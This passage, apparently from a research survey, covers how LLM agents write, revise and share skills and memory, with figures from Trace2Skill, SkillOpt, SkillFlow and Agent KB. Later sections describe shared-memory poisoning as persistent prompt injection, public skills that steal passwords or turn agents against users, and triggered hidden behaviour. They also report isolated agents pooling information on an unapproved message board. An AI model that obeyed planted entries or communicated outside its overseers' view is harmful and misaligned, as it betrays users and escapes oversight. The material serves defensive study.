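2. Copies of the same model read the traces in parallel, and each proposes a change to the skill. Those that study failures can open the files, compare them with the right answers and test a fix. If they can't find the cause of a failure, the method discards it.
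3. The model merges the proposals in batches, then merges the results, until one set of changes remains. It favours changes that several traces support and drops one-off fixes.

One run produced 323 proposals. Merging them in batches of ten, for example, would take three levels (323 to 33 to 4 to 1). The procedures the proposals most often supported included recalculating formulas and reading the results back, checking the target cells before submitting, and deleting rows in an order that does not corrupt the sheet. A model could probably explain why each of these steps matters but still omit it.

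On 200 held-out tasks, Qwen3.5-122B, a mid-sized open model, scored 27.7% without a skill and 26.2% with one it had written from general knowledge, so writing a skill before practice again did not help. After the model revised that skill using all its traces, it scored 40.2%, or 49.0% when it used only the traces of failures. With Anthropic's spreadsheet skill, it scored 48.3%, and revising that skill raised the score to 69.8%.

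These results support the objection to SkillsBench's third condition, at least when practice comes with reliable feedback. Here the agent could check its work against correct answers, which the expense agent would not have.

Merging all the proposals at once also worked slightly better for this model than editing the skill after each trace (65.8% against 61.8%, using only failures), and took about three minutes instead of an hour. With a smaller model, neither approach was clearly better. Editing after each trace makes the skill depend on the order of the tasks, and an early fix for an unusual case can affect all later edits.

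Trace2Skill does not test each change before including it. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, make such a test the centre of their method. The agent attempts a batch of practice tasks, and a second model reads the traces and proposes changes to a single skill document. By default it may make at most four edits at a time, falling to two as the process goes on. The agent then tries the edited skill s′ on a separate set of selection tasks, and the system keeps it only if its average score V is higher than that of the current skill s:

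V(s′) > V(s)

A tie counts as a failure. The system saves rejected edits, along with the drop in score, so the second model can avoid proposing them again. It also periodically compares the newer skill with an older one on the same tasks to find any that the agent used to solve but now fails.

SkillOpt raised GPT-5.5's average over six benchmarks from 58.8% to 82.3%. On spreadsheets, the model scored 41.8% without a skill, 43.2% with one written in a single attempt, 72.9% with one written by a human expert, and 80.7% with one produced by SkillOpt. The final skill documents were 300 to 2,000 tokens long and took one to four accepted rounds of edits.

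The exact figures are probably somewhat too high. GPT-5.5's headline scores, 80.7% on spreadsheets and 66.9% on maths, equal the best results in comparisons of different settings. With the default settings, the method scored 77.5% on spreadsheets and 61.3% on maths. Two runs at what appears to be the same default setting also differed by almost five points on maths. The gain on spreadsheets is far too large for either problem to explain, but small differences between versions of the method mean little.

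The acceptance test has a similar weakness. With 50 selection tasks, one lucky answer raises the score by two percentage points, which can be enough to accept an edit that does nothing. The selection tasks must also resemble the real work. If none of them involves a foreign currency, the test will not detect an edit that ruins claims in dollars.

*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) lists several other methods that follow the same pattern, including EvoSkill, which keeps a skill if it raises success on held-out tasks, and SkillAdam, which adjusts the size of its edits. Newer methods on its list count running costs as well as success. The paper also cites a finding that shorter skills can cost more to use, perhaps because the agent has to work out the missing steps.

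### Revising a library as the work goes on

Trace2Skill and SkillOpt produce a skill from a fixed set of practice tasks, but a deployed agent receives tasks one after another and has to revise its skills as it goes. *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with a benchmark of 166 tasks in 20 families. The tasks in a family get harder and differ in content, but they share a workflow, such as combining several sets of accounts into one updated workbook.

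The agent starts each family of tasks with an empty skill library. After every task, it receives its own trace and a description of what was missing or wrong, and it can add, rewrite or delete skills before the next task. Because skills don't carry over between families, the benchmark does not test whether an agent can find the right skill among many unrelated ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 improved the most, from 62.7% to 71.1%, or from 104 completed tasks to 118. GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 52.4% to 46.4%. Of the 11 models, six improved, four declined and one stayed the same, and the average change was less than two points. Several of the smaller changes were a single task.

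Zhao and colleagues conclude that almost any model can write a skill, but few can repair a bad one. Once a mistake entered the library, agents often repeated it in later tasks. The better agents tended to keep one or two skills per family and revise them, while Qwen-Coder-Next accumulated more than five and used them in only 12% of tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex also kept a small library, with about one skill per family, but had the largest loss. It used skills in 85% of tasks, so errors in them could do more harm.

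When Opus 4.6 was given the full history of its earlier tasks instead of skills, it scored 51.0%, well below its score with no history at all. This is consistent with the finding that agents can do well by searching their raw logs, because here the model had to read everything, relevant or not. The result shows that a good skill leaves out a lot of material that would hurt performance.

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), whose benchmarks include SkillFlow, also found uneven gains. It measured separately what four models gained from a new harness and what they gained as the harness's contents evolved. Only GPT-OSS-20B clearly benefited from the evolution, gaining 10.2 points, while the other three gained two points or less.

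### Why a skill can make an agent worse

A skill can lower an agent's score even when its procedure is sound, because it may replace a better one. Let p be the chance that the model succeeds on its own, q the chance that it succeeds when it follows the skill, and u the chance that it follows the skill at all. If it otherwise works as before, having the skill changes its success rate by:

u(q − p)

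Suppose a model always follows a skill that works 80% of the time. A model that would succeed 30% of the time without the skill gains 50 percentage points, but one that would succeed 90% of the time loses 10. A skill written for an older model can therefore reduce the success rate of a newer, more capable one.

In SkillsBench, curated skills raised scores least in mathematics (9.7 points) and software engineering (11.6), where models have had plenty of training, and most in natural science (28.8). Higher starting scores do not fully explain the smaller gains, since models began at 37.6% in software engineering and 42.0% in natural science. The gain seems to depend on whether the skill contains information the model lacks.

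Skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues found that some of these skills prescribed a complicated method where a simple one would do, some replaced a direct approach that worked better, and some led the agent to use software it could not debug. These explanations are plausible, but the losses were small. The largest was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, which could easily be due to chance.

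The evidence of harm is clearer when a model can't carry out the procedure well, which makes q low. Anthropic's spreadsheet skill raised Qwen3.5-122B's score by more than 20 points but cut the smaller Qwen3.5-35B's score from 19.0% to 9.7%. The effect is hard to predict from a model's strength alone. In the SkillOpt experiments, a skill that GPT-5.5 wrote in one attempt raised that model's score on questions about office documents from 33.1% to 51.7%. The same kind of skill lowered GPT-5.4's score from 50.0% to 20.4% and GPT-5.2's from 34.9% to 14.0%, although GPT-5.2 had started at about the same level as GPT-5.5.

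Too much guidance may also reduce the benefit of skills. Tasks with up to three curated skills gained 18 or 19 points, those with four or more gained 10.1, and the five tasks with the longest documentation gained almost nothing. These groups contained different tasks, so the amount of guidance may not be the cause. Li and colleagues suggest that a skill should state when it stops applying and offer a simpler fallback. A developer can also rerun the acceptance test for each new model and include tasks that the model already solves without the skill.

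### Turning the expense note into a script

The expense agent's best note gave the accounting program's date format, an example and the entry that the program had rejected. The agent could turn this into a short script for its skill folder:

```python
def claim_date(day, month, year):
    return f"{year:04d}-{month:02d}-{day:02d}"
```

For the hotel bill of 25 October, the agent calls `claim_date(25, 10, 2026)` and gets 2026-10-25. The script always gives the same output for the same input. If the model got 1% of dates wrong when following the note, it would make about five errors in 500 claims, all of which the script would prevent. A developer can also test the script on a few dates before the agent uses it on a real claim, which is much easier than testing how a model will interpret a sentence.

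The script leaves out the rejected entry, so the agent loses the reason for the rule. If an update makes the program require 25/10/2026, the script will keep producing 2026-10-25, and every claim will fail until the agent works out that its own code is the cause. With the note, the agent could more easily recognise that the rule had changed.

The script also doesn't help the agent read the receipt. An American hotel may print 7 October as 10/07/2026. If the agent takes 10 as the day and 07 as the month, the script will output 2026-07-10, and the program will accept the wrong date because its format is valid.

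The agent can avoid most of these losses by keeping the note in SKILL.md next to the instruction to run the script. The skill should end by opening the preview and checking the date, the hotel's address and the dates of the trip against the receipt. This check makes every claim slightly slower, but neither the script nor the form would detect that the guest had stayed in October.

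## Sharing lessons and skills between agents

Suppose a company gives each of its 50 employees an expense agent. If every agent keeps its own notes and skills, the accounting program may reject 50 claims before all the agents know its date format. If they share one store, a single rejection can be enough. In terms of the earlier formula, all the agents then update the same stored state:

Sₜ₊₁ = U(Sₜ, τₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, rₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

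Here, i is the agent that did the latest task. Sharing lessons is a second form of crowd-sourcing. Its effects last longer than those of a debate or a vote because agents that took no part in a task can still use the lessons from it. The agents also share mistakes, so one wrong note can spoil the claims of all 50 employees.

Programming agents waste effort rediscovering the same facts. In *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, Dolezal (2026) examined 107 sessions of agents working on one software project and found 68 facts that came up on more than one ticket (a request for a change). In 59 of the sessions, spread over 40 tickets, the agents learned the same build requirement. Dolezal works for Dosu, which sells a shared store for such findings, but the count makes it plausible that sharing could save work.

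### Agent KB

In *AGENT KB*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a shared knowledge base from task traces. For general questions, they drew on four datasets totaling 7,502 tasks, many of which involve searching the web. For programming, they used about 3,000 traces from three other collections.

The store contains entries in a standard format rather than raw traces. To create them, people first annotated some failures and explained how to fix them. A language model then used these annotations as examples to turn other traces, successful and failed, into entries. Each entry describes a type of problem and the steps that solve it, and can also include the goal, known ways of failing, and context such as the field and difficulty.

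In the main test, an agent used the store as follows:

1. The execution agent attempts the task.
2. A "student" agent retrieves entries about the overall workflow.
3. A "teacher" agent summarises the trace, looks for errors and retrieves entries about the steps that went wrong.
4. These two agents adapt the entries to the task and give the execution agent advice, without knowing whether its answer was right.
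5. The execution agent tries again.

One task asked for the distance between two atoms in a protein file. Without the store, the agent read the first two atom lines, which often belong to the surrounding solvent, and answered 0.961 ångströms. The store included rules to skip irrelevant records and compare the result with known bond lengths. With these rules, the agent chose the right atoms and answered 1.456 ångströms.

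Tang and colleagues ran the system on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for general assistants. In the most striking result, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, went from solving 46 of the 86 medium-difficulty tasks (53.49%) to solving 63 (73.26%). But the lower score is for one attempt, while the higher one counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The results for all 165 tasks show how much the extra attempts matter.

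| GPT-4.1 on GAIA | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No store, one attempt | 91 | 55.15% |
| Store, second attempt at every task | 101 | 61.21% |
| Store, second attempt only after a failure | 111 | 67.27% |
| No store, best of three attempts | 113 | 68.48% |
| Store and other improvements, best of three attempts | 122 | 73.94% |

When the agent and the baseline each get three attempts, the gain is about 5.5 percentage points, some of which may come from the other improvements, including correcting the format of answers. In the version with a second attempt at every task, the agent solved ten more tasks than the baseline. When Tang and colleagues removed retrieval, it still solved four more, so the stored entries account for about six of the ten.

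Without the adaptation in step 4, the score fell back to 55.15%, the same as with no store. When the agents retrieved raw traces instead of the condensed entries, they reached 58.18%, only one task more than without retrieval. Kumar's agents did well by searching raw logs, but those logs recorded their own work. Traces from other tasks may need more preparation before an agent can use them.

With the store, GPT-4.1 solved 25 tasks that it had failed before, but it also failed 15 that it had solved. If the store had no effect, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time. Claude 3.7 gained 22 tasks and lost 11, which makes a real benefit more likely. But neither model improved on the 26 hardest tasks with this version of the store.

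On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, all six models did better with the store. Letting the agent run longer seems to give part of the same gain. With a limit of 50 steps, the store raised o3-mini's score from 23.00% to 31.67%. With 100 steps, o3-mini scored 29.33% without the store and 33.67% with it.

### Passing on skills through a common server

Tang and colleagues filled their store before the test, so they did not examine what happens when many agents keep adding to it. *Rethinking Agent Design* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for this. Its agents play computer games by looking at the screen and moving the mouse, and a skill is a sequence of such actions. All the agents take skills from one library on a server, so when one discovers a better skill, the others can use it immediately. The system removes a skill if it keeps getting poor evaluations from the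 agents that try it. A language model can also write a new version of a skill, which replaces the old one if it works better.

The experiments used only one agent, so they provide no evidence that agents improve faster by sharing skills. The agent ran on GPT-4o and started with no knowledge of the card game Slay the Spire. It cleared 13 floors, while GPT-4o on its own cleared one. In a separate test of four short rounds, the agent began each round with the skills from the previous one. It started the last round with 96 skills, and its progress rose from six floors to eight. These results are some evidence that a skill library can help the agent that built it.

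These skills would also be hard to share widely, because they repeat fixed actions and do not work in another game. Du and colleagues list concurrent edits, incompatible refinements and redundant additions as unsolved problems for a library with many contributors. They suggest recording each version and giving more weight to contributors that have earned trust.

### Conflicting entries

Two notes that contradict each other can both be correct if they apply to different versions of a program. Suppose half of the company's offices move to a new version of the accounting program, which requires dates in the form 25/10/2026. Agents in those offices store the new format, while agents in the other offices keep confirming the old one. An agent that retrieves both notes has to guess which format to use unless each note includes the version it applies to.

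Outdated memories can make an agent perform worse than having no memory at all. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which facts changed over time. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

Settling a conflict between notes by counting how many agents support each one has the same weakness as voting among copies of one model. If one agent stores a wrong format and 20 others read the note and repeat it, the store contains 21 statements based on one observation. Agents should therefore count a confirmation only if it comes from a new test, such as submitting a claim and seeing that the program accepts it and displays the right date.

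A link to the evidence helps only if someone checks it. Dolezal found that pages made from the coding sessions correctly connected failures with their fixes, but some contained wrong file paths, and one cited a source that did not support its claim.

A good entry can also be harder to find in a larger store. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a test on recurring puzzles in which an agent had stored a rule for each one. The agent's harness chose six memory entries before the agent saw each puzzle, and it included the right rule in only 40 of the 154 cases where that rule was available. This test used a single agent's memory, and a store with many contributors would give the harness more entries to choose from.

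### Lessons that suit one model and not another

The same advice can help one model and hold back another, as the spreadsheet skill did with the two sizes of Qwen. The problem also affects instructions on how to use the store. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese account of Anthropic's memory study, reports that Sonnet 4.6 read its notes first for less than half of its answers. When the researchers told it to read them first and then check its explanations for past mistakes, its score nearly doubled. Lorica reports a rise from 0.364 to 0.641 for an older model, apparently in the same test.

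Newer models relied less on such instructions. Sonnet 5 read its notes first about nine times out of ten without a reminder. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit they had gained from memory under a rule to record only failures.

A company whose agents run on several models could therefore share facts more safely than working methods. The accounting program's date format is the same for every model, but advice to check each entry three times may help only a careless model. An entry about a working method should list the models it was tested on.

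### Simultaneous edits

Agents that share a file can erase each other's work even if everything they write is correct. Suppose two agents open a table with 10 rows. One adds a row about hotel bills and saves the whole table. The other, still working from its 10-row copy, adds a row about taxis and saves. The table now has 11 rows instead of 12, because the second save removed the row about hotel bills.

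Lorica reports a case of this kind from Anthropic's *The components of agent memory*. 机器之心 explains that the task simulated the purchase of a company. Several agents read a set of contracts and built a wiki, with the terms of all the contracts in one shared table. They overwrote each other's entries, summarised some terms badly and omitted others. A model then wrote a legal brief from the wiki, and the brief covered only 41 of the 57 facts on the grading list, after losses in both the table and the writing. Lorica reports that a version with one page per contract captured all 57.

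To fix this, the researchers had Claude study the failures, revise the instructions for building the wiki and build it again. In the new version, each contract had its own page, written by a single agent and quoting the terms word for word. Any of these three changes could have improved the brief, and so could the new emphasis on contract terms. The researchers also measured the improvement on the same task whose failures had guided the revision. Overwriting did happen, but we can't tell from this experiment how many of the 16 missing facts it caused.

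Giving each page one author is still sensible, because it prevents conflicting edits with little downside. Where several agents must edit the same page, the store can reject a save if the page has changed since the agent read it, so that the agent has to read it again. Anthropic advertises that several agents can use its shared stores at once without overwriting each other's edits. However, two agents can still save contradictory notes on different pages.

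### Planted entries

The contributors discussed so far have all meant well. Poisoning means deliberately planting a false or harmful entry in a store that other agents read. It is a lasting form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads as part of its work.

An ordinary prompt injection affects only the agent that reads the malicious text, and its effect usually ends with the session. If that agent copies the text into a shared store, other agents will read it long after the attack. If each of the 50 expense agents files two claims a week and reads the date note every time, together they will read a poisoned version of that note 100 times a week. Retrieval also makes them likely to read it during the kind of task it is meant to affect.

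The entry may also become harder to recognise as malicious over time. An instruction to send receipts to an unfamiliar address looks suspicious on a web page, but once an agent has condensed the page into a lesson, it looks like something another agent learned from experience. If a later clean-up merges the entry with legitimate notes, deleting the original entry no longer removes the instruction.

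Occasional sabotage did little harm to ACE, the note-taking method, but the bad advice didn't target any particular task. An attacker may need only one entry that changes how an agent handles one kind of payment, and such an entry could leave the average score unchanged.

For the same reason, an acceptance test that measures only task success offers little protection. A skill can do its job correctly and still steal data. *SKILLLITE* (2026) also cites research on skills whose hidden behaviour stays inactive until a particular trigger appears, which a short test could easily miss.

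### Malicious skills in public collections

Public skill collections let people share procedures with strangers, and attackers have used them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026, about three months after the format appeared. Neither registry vetted its skills centrally. One malicious skill they found was described as a simple calculator, but its code gave an attacker remote access to the user's computer.

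Liu and colleagues searched the code for suspicious patterns and used GPT-5.2 to help examine the written instructions. They found 4,287 skills that matched a pattern and ran them in sealed environments containing fake passwords. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and the researchers confirmed 157 as malicious after reviewing them by hand. Comparing this scan with two earlier ones they cite shows that the share of skills counted as dangerous depends heavily on the definition.

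| What the researchers counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Potentially risky patterns (earlier scan) | 26.1% |
| A "critical" rating from Cisco's scanner (earlier scan) | 10.7% |
| A match with a suspicious pattern (Liu and colleagues) | 4.4% |
| Suspicious behaviour when run (Liu and colleagues) | 0.8% |
| Confirmed malicious behaviour (Liu and colleagues) | 0.16% |

The last figure is about one skill in 630, so someone who installed 20 skills at random would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one confirmed case. The true share is probably higher, because Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and ran the others for at most a minute at a time.

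Most of the confirmed malicious skills either stole passwords and other data through their code or used written instructions to turn the agent against its user. A single attacker, who imitated well-known brands, produced 54.1% of these skills. The registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them.

More malicious skills turned up within months. In March, *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and two reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious. The paper reports 262 previously undisclosed cases in three registries that already claimed to run security checks. In May, *Technical Report* (2026) described 76 confirmed cases in an old copy of ClawHub, another public registry. That number is a minimum, because there was not enough time to review everything the detectors had flagged. It also counts copies separately when attackers republished the same skill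 under a new name. In June, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) still found malicious skills that users could install from live marketplaces.

These counts should not be added together, since the collections overlap and the methods differ. The fake passwords show that some skills would have stolen real ones, but the counts are of skills, not victims, so they don't show how many people lost anything. An older type of software collection gives reason for concern. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that 74.8% of malicious packages in PyPI, the public library for Python, reached end users.

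A skill with excessive permissions is risky even if its author meant no harm, so *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) separates malicious intent from the power that a skill gives an agent. It cites a study by Nöther and others of 473 popular skills, most of which could carry out a malicious action under some configuration. That study searched for harmful configurations, so its result does not mean that most popular skills are harmful as installed.

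### Defences

Scanning removes some malicious skills but misses many, including the 262 cases in registries with security checks. It also raises false alarms; reviewers rejected 220 of the 620 warnings in *MalSkills*. According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), researchers have mostly studied malicious instructions and given less attention to the code that comes with a skill.

Provenance records, such as Anthropic's log of who wrote each entry, help after an attack because a developer who finds one poisoned note can look for others from the same source. Tracing a merged entry this way would require a list of all its sources. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that the company's memory stores save every change as a permanent version, so developers can see what an entry used to contain and restore it. Restoring a store cannot undo a payment that an agent has already made.

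Review can stop a bad entry before other agents read it. When Anthropic's dreaming process reorganises a store, developers can apply the changes automatically or check them first, according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents*. But reviewers can miss problems, especially since some malicious skills contain instructions that are hidden from a person reading the file. Running a new skill in a sealed environment with fake passwords, as Liu and colleagues did, can reveal behaviour that a reviewer would miss.

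Restricted permissions are probably the most dependable of these defences, because they limit the damage even when nobody has noticed the attack. Liu and colleagues found that an installed skill typically gets all the powers of the user's account. But a calculator skill does not need internet access, and a skill for expense claims does not need the user's passwords for other programs. Permissions cannot prevent every misuse, because a skill that is allowed to submit claims can still submit a false one.

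Restricting where agents can write matters as much as restricting what a skill can do. Anthropic gives the example of a company-wide store that agents can only read, alongside personal stores that they can also change. An attacker who fools one agent can then poison that agent's notes but not everyone's. This works only if the agents have no other way to share information. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had pooled information on an unapproved message board.

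The expense agents could combine these measures. When an agent notes a new date format, it can use the note for its own claims at once but has to propose it for the common store. A reviewer then tries the format in a test copy of the accounting program and publishes the note with its source and the program's version. If this takes a day, some of the other 49 agents will have claims rejected for the same reason in the meantime. That delay is acceptable for a date format, but the company should require a person's approval for a change to the bank account that receives the money, however long it takes.

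## Self-driven evolution: agents that set their own practice

In most of the systems described so far, the tasks come from outside. A user files a claim or a researcher supplies practice tasks, and the agent learns from whatever arrives. In self-driven evolution, the agent also chooses what to learn. If G is the rule it uses to pick the next task x, the learning loop gains a step:

xₜ₊₁ = G(Sₜ₊₁)

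The stored state now affects which experience the agent gets next, as well as how it handles that experience.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues also put teacher-student pairs and role-changing groups in this category. But the teacher decides when to step in, by estimating how much an explanation would help, so the student does not direct its own learning. The groups work on a problem that someone gave them, which makes them closer to crowd-sourcing. Who chose the task is a more useful criterion because an observer can check it. It also identifies a difficulty that the other mechanisms mostly avoid, since a task that an agent has just invented comes with no test of whether the agent succeeded.

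### LMA3: invented goals in a simulated kitchen

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, built LMA3 to pursue goals of its own ("autotelic" means roughly that). The agent acts in a text-based kitchen with seven ingredients, four tools and no assigned goals. It has 25 actions per episode, and GPT-3.5, now a very old model, handles the goals:

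1. **Propose.** GPT-3.5 reads the log of the last episode and up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached. It suggests a harder goal made up of two to four of them.
2. **Act.** The agent replays its stored actions for each sub-goal, then tries random actions, favouring those it has rarely used.
3. **Describe.** GPT-3.5 reads the new log and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, intended or not.
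4. **Judge.** In a separate step, GPT-3.5 decides which of the proposed goals and descriptions the agent really achieved.
5. **Store.** For each achievement from step 3 that passes, the agent keeps the shortest sequence of actions that produced it.

One invented goal was to serve a fried yellow potato and a roasted red apple on a dining chair. GPT-3.5 split it into frying the potato, roasting the apple and putting both on the chair. For the first 4,000 of 10,000 episodes, however, the agent skipped step 1 and repeated goals it had already come across. Step 3 made this possible by turning accidents, such as opening the fridge, into goals with known solutions.

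LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals. Colas and colleagues checked its stored actions against 69 goals that people had written, such as slicing a potato, and found solutions to 98% of them. The agent also reached 98% without invented goals or extra human hints, and 99% with invented goals but no hints. Inventing goals therefore made no real difference on this test, probably because random actions and good descriptions were enough for such simple goals.

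Inventing goals slightly increased the variety of what the agent achieved, but replacing 11 simple examples in the description prompt with more elaborate ones increased it more. Nearly all the invented goals were recipes, which Colas and colleagues attribute to the narrow environment. The kitchen started in the same state every time and responded in the same way, so a stored sequence always worked again. The experiment does not show whether the agent could cook in a different kitchen.

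### Voyager's automatic curriculum

Voyager, the Minecraft agent with a library of programs, has a more open world to practise in. GPT-4 automatically writes its curriculum, an ordered series of tasks for learning, as the game goes on. The prompt includes the agent's position, health, possessions and surroundings, and the tasks it has completed and failed. GPT-4's instructions are to discover as many diverse things as possible without choosing a task that is too hard. In a desert, for example, the agent should learn to collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

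When Wang and colleagues replaced Voyager's curriculum with a random one, the agent found 93% fewer different items. If the full system found 63 items, as in the main test, the agent found about four with the random curriculum. A curriculum written by hand also did worse than GPT-4's because it could not adjust to what the agent had or where it was.

The 93% drop is strong evidence that order matters in Minecraft, where the agent needs a wooden pickaxe to get stone and a stone pickaxe to get iron. A random series of tasks will often include something the agent cannot yet make. The test also measured variety, which was exactly what the prompt called for. GPT-4's training data included a great deal of text about Minecraft, so it could suggest a sensible order from the start. It would not have that background for a company's accounting program.

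People also set the direction of Voyager's practice, and GPT-4 chose the tasks within it. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), which adds image input to Voyager, the original curriculum prompt focuses on collecting resources, from wood to diamond.

### GenericAgent's skill tree

GenericAgent, a general-purpose agent released in April 2026, practises when its user has no work for it. It keeps a "skill tree", a list of its skills sorted into categories, with a count of how often it has used each one. By default, a timer prompts the agent every six minutes to consult its instructions for exploring. If it has no practice tasks waiting, it draws up a list and gives each candidate a score:

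score = 0.3 × breadth + 0.2 × depth + 0.3 × usefulness + 0.2 × novelty

The language model estimates usefulness and novelty on a scale from 1 to 10. The other two come from the skill tree:

breadth = 10 × max(0, 1 − n / (n̄ + 1))

depth = 10 × u / (uₘₐₓ + 1)

Here n is the number of skills in the task's category, n̄ is the average across categories, u is how often the agent has used the skill, and uₘₐₓ is the count for its most-used skill. Breadth favours categories with few skills, and depth favours improving skills the agent uses a lot.

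Suppose the expense agent worked this way and had nine skills for filling in forms, five for reading receipts and one for currencies. It has used its hotel-claim skill, one of the nine, 40 times, more than any other. With plausible estimates for the last two parts, the scores would be:

| Possible practice task | Breadth | Depth | Usefulness | Novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to file claims in a new currency | 8.3 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 6.4 |
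| Improve the hotel-claim skill | 0 | 9.8 | 8 | 2 | 4.8 |

The agent would practise currencies first. It would search its tree for related skills, try a solution in a temporary folder, write a report, and update the tree. It also documents failed experiments so that later plans can avoid repeating them. The rules forbid access to passwords and to the agent's core code.

This method's weakness is that it counts skills without measuring how well they work. If the hotel-claim skill failed half the time, neither breadth nor depth would change. The method therefore flags a category with a single excellent skill as a gap and overlooks a category with nine bad ones.

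GenericAgent has a rule for correcting its priorities. If a task scored above 8 but the agent uses the result fewer than three times in 30 days, the part that contributed most to the score loses 10% of its weight. If a task scored below 5 but the agent uses the result more than five times, that part gains 10%. But a completely new skill has a depth of zero, so with the starting weights it cannot score above 8. The agent could therefore fill its tree with new skills that nobody needs without triggering the first correction. The developers call the rule preliminary and acknowledge that they lack the long-term data to show that it works.

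The researchers also chose the tasks in their tests of self-evolution. Over nine rounds of similar research tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub, the agent's token use fell from 222,203 to 23,010. This is good evidence that the agent can turn experience into procedures that use fewer tokens, but it does not show that the agent can choose good practice tasks for itself.

### Chosen practice against random practice

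To test whether choosing its own practice helps an agent, researchers have to give two agents the same amount of practice and let only one choose. *What to Practice Next?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. Two groups of agents practised tasks from a fixed pool, one in random order and the other in an order that a selection program adjusted after each result. Both groups started from the same stored state and had the same number of practice rounds. The researchers then froze the stored state and gave each agent one attempt at every held-out task. The base model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

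The program estimates the agent's abilities with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that the chance of success depends on several abilities s, on how much the task draws on each of them (a), and on the task's difficulty d:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s − d))

Suppose an agent has 0.8 of one ability and 0.3 of another. Two tasks, both of difficulty 2, each draw on a different one of these abilities with a strength of 4. The agent would succeed 77% of the time on the task that needs the stronger ability and 31% of the time on the other. The program estimates these abilities from the agent's successes and failures. It then favours tasks it expects to raise the weak ones, with a bonus for tasks whose effect is uncertain.

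Zhang and colleagues tried this with three ways of storing experience: a bank of skills from a system called SkillRL, ExpeL's lessons, and a version of Reflexion that shares its reflections across tasks. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld's household tasks and WebShop's shopping tasks, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Stored experience and benchmark | Random practice | Selected practice | Gain in points |
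|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, ALFWorld | 57.7% ± 5.0 | 59.2% ± 0.4 | 1.5 |
| ExpeL, ALFWorld | 26.1% ± 3.7 | 39.3% ± 5.0 | 13.2 |
| Shared Reflexion, ALFWorld | 30.1% ± 5.0 | 36.3% ± 3.0 | 6.2 |
| SkillRL, WebShop | 34.7% ± 1.3 | 36.6% ± 1.1 | 1.9 |
| ExpeL, WebShop | 19.3% ± 1.8 | 20.2% ± 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Shared Reflexion, WebShop | 18.3% ± 6.2 | 21.4% ± 0.5 | 3.1 |

Selected practice did better than random practice in all six settings, but only ExpeL's gain on ALFWorld is large compared with the variation between runs. On WebShop, ExpeL's average score with partial credit fell from 56.0% to 47.2%, even though it completed slightly more purchases perfectly. A second version of the selection program did slightly worse than random practice in one setting. Choosing practice well can probably help, but the usual size of the benefit is unclear.

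They also don't show whether a language model can choose the tasks. In this experiment, a statistical program chose from tasks that people had written and whose outcomes could be checked reliably.

When models direct their own exploration, the results can be poor. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), models had up to 100 steps to explore an environment before any task was assigned. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, reached only 22.2% and 28.5% of the checkpoints on average, often because they repeated themselves or stopped early. A fixed model then attempted tasks using the explorers' observations. It could perform worse after shallow or repetitive exploration than after none, because the observations were incomplete or irrelevant.

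Of these studies, Voyager comes closest to comparing self-chosen practice with assigned practice, because it tested the agent's own curriculum against a hand-written one. However, the agent ran on GPT-4, whose training data already included information about Minecraft.

### The argument for self-directed learning

The argument that an agent can direct its own learning has four premises:

1. It can tell what it cannot yet do.
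2. It can propose tasks slightly beyond its present ability.
3. It can recognise when it has succeeded.
4. It can choose practice that matters to its users.

If they all hold, an agent could keep improving without anyone supplying tasks or marking the results.

Models tend to review their own answers poorly, which is evidence against the idea that an agent can tell what it cannot do. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) found a related problem when they let an agent read its own source code. It could answer questions about "the agent" in the files but failed when asked similar questions about itself.

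But an agent can find its weaknesses without looking inside itself by keeping a record of its failures. Voyager's prompt lists failed tasks, and Zhang and colleagues' selection program uses only successes and failures. The agent in *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (Robol and Giorgini, 2026) uses another outside signal. It starts learning when it meets information that its current knowledge and goals cannot handle. In early tests it found workable goals this way, but struggled to keep its new behaviours stable as the environment became more complex. A record of failures is also limited to what the agent has tried and the failures that were detected.

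Agents also find it hard to propose tasks of the right difficulty. They learn little from tasks they always complete or can never complete. Nachkov and colleagues studied an agent running on Qwen3-4B, a small model, which chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. It completed these tasks very well, which suggests that they were too easy. The researchers think it chose them because they are common in training data. Voyager had the opposite problem when it proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in Minecraft at the time.

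Impossible tasks are the smaller problem, because Voyager gives up on a task after four rounds and moves on. Better instructions can also partly remedy repetition. Nachkov's agent proposed the most varied tasks when it was told to store each task with its actions and outcome. Larger models may also choose better tasks, but that study was qualitative and used only one model.

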